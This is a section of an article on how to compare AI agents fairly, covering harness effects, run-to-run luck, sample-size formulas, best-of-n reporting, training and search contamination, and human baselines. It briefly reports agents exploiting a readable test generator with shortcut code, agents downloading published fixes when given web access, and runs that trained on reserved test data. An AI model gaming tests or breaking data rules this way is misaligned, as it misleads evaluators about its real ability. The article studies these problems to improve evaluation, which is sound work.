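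Lv and colleagues keep their best-known values fixed throughout the study, even after an agent has beaten them, so some of their flow-shop gaps are negative. Fixed values keep the agents comparable with one another, but a later study with updated records would report larger gaps for the same schedules. Published gaps therefore need to include the reference values, or at least their date.

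## What makes a comparison between agents, or with people, fair?

Even when two agents work on the same problem with the same validator and scale, their scores may not show which agent is better. Part of the difference may come from the harness, luck, and what a model has already read about the problem. Human opponents also rarely have the same time, preparation or computers as the agent.

### One model, two scores

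A simple example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The table gives the score and the cost of the test.

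| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap between the harnesses is still almost 36 points. The measured benefit of more effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing in the other, where there was little left to gain.

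Standard scores are useful for comparing models from different companies in a common harness, while Provider Adapter scores are useful to buyers who want to know how a model performs in the harness it will actually run in. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score would be a mistake.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in one harness and 55.4 per cent in another on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. But many published gaps of this kind rest on a single run in each harness, so some may be due to chance.

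*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of switching harness with that of rerunning the same harness unchanged. It tested seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 difficult repair tasks, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did a rerun. Averaged over the seven models, no harness did measurably better than another.

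Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of repairs, where it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 difficult repairs. An organiser therefore can't correct for a harness by adding a fixed number of points. In a study of industrial problems, Lv and colleagues ran each coding agent as one model in one harness, so the results rank those pairs and don't show how much of Kimi K3's lead in glass cutting comes from the model.

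### Changing one thing at a time

Budanaz and colleagues designed HPCAgent-Bench (October 2026) to separate these effects. Its agents try to speed up small numerical programs, called kernels. The researchers test an agent, change one part of it, such as the harness, a tool or a packet of written advice (a *skill*), and test it again on the same kernels. They compare speeds only on kernels that both versions solve, and compare models in the same way.

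They give an invented example with eight kernels. On the seven that both versions solve, the average speed-up rises from 2.44 to 2.97, a ratio of 1.22. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.71 to 2.00. The change could therefore have had any effect from cutting the programs' speed by 29 per cent to doubling it.

Budanaz and colleagues call a change equivalent to no change only if the data rule out an effect larger than a factor of 1.2. If the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, the result is inconclusive. For the harness test, they replaced Claude Code with two others on 20 kernels:

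| New harness | Model | Speed relative to Claude Code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.48 | 0.92–2.39 |
| mini-SWE-agent | OSS-120B | 0.99 | 0.65–1.53 |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.01 | 0.72–1.41 |
| OpenHands | OSS-120B | 1.09 | 0.78–1.56 |

Every interval includes 1, so even the 48 per cent lead in the first row may be luck. With one run on each of 20 kernels, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 to 2 times. It gives no evidence that the harnesses differ in speed, but it can't show that they are equally good. The only clear difference was that OpenHands cost 2.2 times as much as Claude Code with OSS-120B.

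The result is more informative for one skill, a packet of advice on the programming language and parallel computing. The skill changed speed by a factor of 1.05 over 20 comparisons, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.11. This interval is narrow enough to conclude that the skill made no practical difference to speed.

The gap between two models also depended on the task. Qwen3.8-27B's code ran 1.26 times as fast as OSS-120B's on simple C loops, but 7.3 times as fast on machine-learning programs for a graphics processor. All three models in the study have open weights, so these results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

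The test data can favour one agent as well. For one kernel, a program must find the first number above a threshold in a long list. Agents could read the code that generated the test lists, which always put the only such number between 40 and 70 per cent of the way along. Twelve final programs searched that stretch first and looked elsewhere only if they found nothing. They were correct on every list the code generated. But if a list of 1,000 numbers has values above the threshold at positions 100 and 500, such a program returns 500 instead of 100.

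A second generator, which agents could not read, put an earlier match in every list, and the validator rejected the programs that used the shortcut. Seven of Qwen3.8-27B's 12 answers and five of Kimi-K2.7's nine used it, but none of OSS-120B's 15 did. Testing with only the visible generator would therefore have given Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.7 an unearned advantage over OSS-120B.

### How many runs are enough?

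Budanaz and colleagues measured luck directly by running two models 20 times each on four kernels. On a text-search kernel, at the default settings, Qwen3.8-27B's programs ranged from half to almost 100 times the original speed. The programs used different algorithms. Five used the textbook method and had a median of 0.9 times the original speed, while four combined a lookup table with parallel processing and had a median of 79 times.

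The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart depends on this variation. Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of *s* from run to run, and their true averages differ by *g*. After *n* runs each, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

An organiser might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and at most a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For this, *g* has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5 per cent and 0.84 for the 80 per cent). Solving for *n* gives

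n = 2 × 2.8² × s² / g² ≈ 16 × s² / g²

If scores vary by 100 points and one agent is truly 50 points better, the organiser needs 16 × 10,000 / 2,500 = 64 runs of each agent. The table shows the runs needed for other gaps with the same variation, and the chance that the worse agent wins a shorter comparison.

| True gap | Runs needed per agent | Worse agent wins, one run each | Worse agent wins, three runs each |
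|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 4 | 8% | under 1% |
| 100 points | 16 | 24% | 11% |
| 50 points | 64 | 36% | 27% |
| 25 points | 256 | 43% | 38% |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. At eight hours a run, 64 runs of two agents take 1,024 hours.

Real agents can vary this much. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each using two models in turn, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings of agent and model 52 times, and scored each program by the chance that it rated a delayed flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the difference of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. When agents were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.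 By the formula above, telling the agents apart would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

Luck only partly cancels out over many tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each test of 500 software repairs ten times and found that the overall score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Detecting a two-point difference would take about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference would take 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies similar calculations to methods for improving agents. The median lead reported in nine papers was 3.4 points, and confirming a lead of that size takes 5 to 23 runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

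These must be runs of the whole agent, not of its finished program. So *n* is 1 for comparing the agents in Lv and colleagues' study, which gives no estimate of *s*.

### The best of how many?

Reporting only the best run favours the agent with more runs. Suppose two equally good agents average 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 100, and one runs ten times while the other runs twice. The first agent has an 83 per cent chance of getting the highest score. Its best score is about 1,154 on average, against 1,056 for the second agent. The second agent would have to average almost 100 points more per run to make up for having eight fewer runs.

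In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained from switching to a larger model. A company that compared the smaller model's best of three attempts with a single run of the larger model could easily miss the larger model's advantage.

The highest-scoring run most needs checking for rule violations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for testing, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

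It is reasonable to measure the best of several runs if the user would also make several attempts and keep the best. Each agent then needs the same number of attempts or the same total budget, and evaluators should also report the average. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9 per cent in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five.

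### What the agent may already have read

Teams have published winning or high-ranking methods from several of these contests, including GTOC 9 and the glass-cutting challenge, and the code for the truck-loading solver is on GitHub. A newer model may have learned from all of this material, an advantage the original teams did not have.

Lv and colleagues counted whatever a model had learned in training as part of its ability, even when an agent had to write a solver from scratch. This is reasonable for measuring what an agent can deliver, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have invented the method.

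An agent with internet access can download a published solution instead of working one out. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71 per cent of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. A search may reveal only that the question comes from a known benchmark, turn up context that makes the question easier, or give the answer. In a ROADEF test, an agent might learn that the data come from the 2018 contest, read the champion's paper, or download a finished cutting plan. The agent would still have to write a difficult program after reading the champion's paper, but not after downloading the plan.

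An agent can't have copied a score that beats every published one. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) reports such scores on three families of scheduling problems. In one family, a solver that an agent wrote in 102 minutes for about $10 improved on the best published schedules for all ten instances. The agent may still have used ideas from the literature, and the argument applies only to record-breaking results. In the MIPLIB tests, for example, a few of the optimal solutions were already published.

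Organisers can only partly prevent agents from benefiting from published solutions. An unpublished problem, like the one from KIRO 2018, has no solution online, but few people may have tried it, which leaves fewer human results to compare an agent's with. A new edition of a contest provides strong human results, but there is only a short time before teams start publishing their methods. New editions also resemble older ones, so a model trained on accounts of GTOC 12 can reuse what worked well there. TheAntipodes, for example, used beam search followed by sequential convex programming again in GTOC 13.

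Changing the data takes less work than writing new problems, but it exposes only memorised answers, not memorised methods. The FrontierOR Challenge uses new data throughout and new problems in its final. Wang and colleagues score main-track programs on instances they will never publish, and keep a separate set for teams that solve instances on their own machines. The main track's ban on network access covers only the finished programs, so a team or its agent can still search the web while writing them.

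GTOC teams rely heavily on published methods, so it would be odd to forbid an agent from using them. But an agent that attempts GTOC 12 today may also know how the 2023 contest turned out, which no entrant knew then. Although organisers can let both sides use literature from before the contest, they can't remove later papers from a model's training, so a new edition is the fairest test against people. A company that just wants good delivery routes can still accept a solution based on somebody else's paper.

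### Which people, and for which question?

Even the time each side spent is hard to compare. Suppose ten engineers each work 20 hours a week on a four-week contest, and an AI system runs 20 copies of an agent for one day. The system is 28 times as fast in calendar time, but the engineers work 800 hours in total and the agents 480, a ratio of only 1.7.

Competitors also differ in their computers and preparation. One entrant in GTOC 13 used two laptops, and the winner of ISUCON 2026 had spent more than three months preparing. Developers who write expert advice into an agent's harness are also preparing, so a report that includes one side's preparation should include the other's.

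Rivals' scores also help. A GTOC team that sees a higher score on the leaderboard knows a better solution exists and can keep looking. An agent working alone with 15,000 points cannot tell whether that is close to the limit. Organisers could show it the old leaderboard, ideally as it stood at the same point in the contest, because the final scores would give it information the teams didn't have while they were working.

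The right human baseline depends on the question:

| Question | People to compare with |
|---|---|
| Could the agent have won this contest? | Entrants working on the same new problem at the same time, under the same rules |
| Is its answer as good as any known? | Whoever holds the best published result, however long it took |
| Does it improve on existing software? | A specialist with a short, stated time to tune that software |
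| How long would a person need to match it? | Experts whose scores the organisers record at several points |
| Should our engineers use it? | The company's own engineers, with and without the agent |

Using the wrong row can reverse the conclusion. For example, the agents' versions of the travelling salesman solver EAX easily beat EAX with its default setting, but not EAX with one number changed. Beating many entrants can also mean little if a large share of them scored very poorly, as in GTOC 12. Live contests where everyone may use an agent, such as ISUCON 2026, no longer provide a baseline of people working without agents.

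Reports often leave out what a reader needs to choose the right row. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image understanding and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated how much time people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Most of this would also apply to an engineering contest, where a report should add team size, hours worked, computers used, preparation and access to rivals' scores.

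### What others need to repeat the test

A useful report of an agent's score, such as "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent", also gives the exact model, the harness version, the instructions, the tools, the reasoning effort, the limits on time and computing power, and the rules on internet access. It states how many runs there were, how the researchers chose the one they reported, and what happened to failed or rule-breaking runs. The harness version matters because, as Liu and Han note, popular harnesses get more than two updates a day.

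To compare agents' costs fairly, testers need to count new input, repeated input and output tokens separately. Providers usually charge less for input they have recently processed, and agents send the same text many times. In Budanaz and colleagues' study, OpenHands with Qwen3.8-27B used 4 per cent more tokens than Claude Code when repeated input was excluded, but less than half as many when it was counted in full. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that, at list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another, mainly because of repeated input.

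Even with all these details, other researchers may not be able to repeat the test exactly. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and harness versions, but the companies hosting the models could change the models behind those names. If the report includes the result of every run, other researchers can still check whether new scores fall in the same range. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every program their agents delivered, and Budanaz and colleagues released every token count.

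Competitions can't always be this open. In the FrontierOR Challenge, Wang and colleagues will see the code of the main-track finalists' agents but will publish submitted code only if the team agrees, so outsiders may see only the scores.
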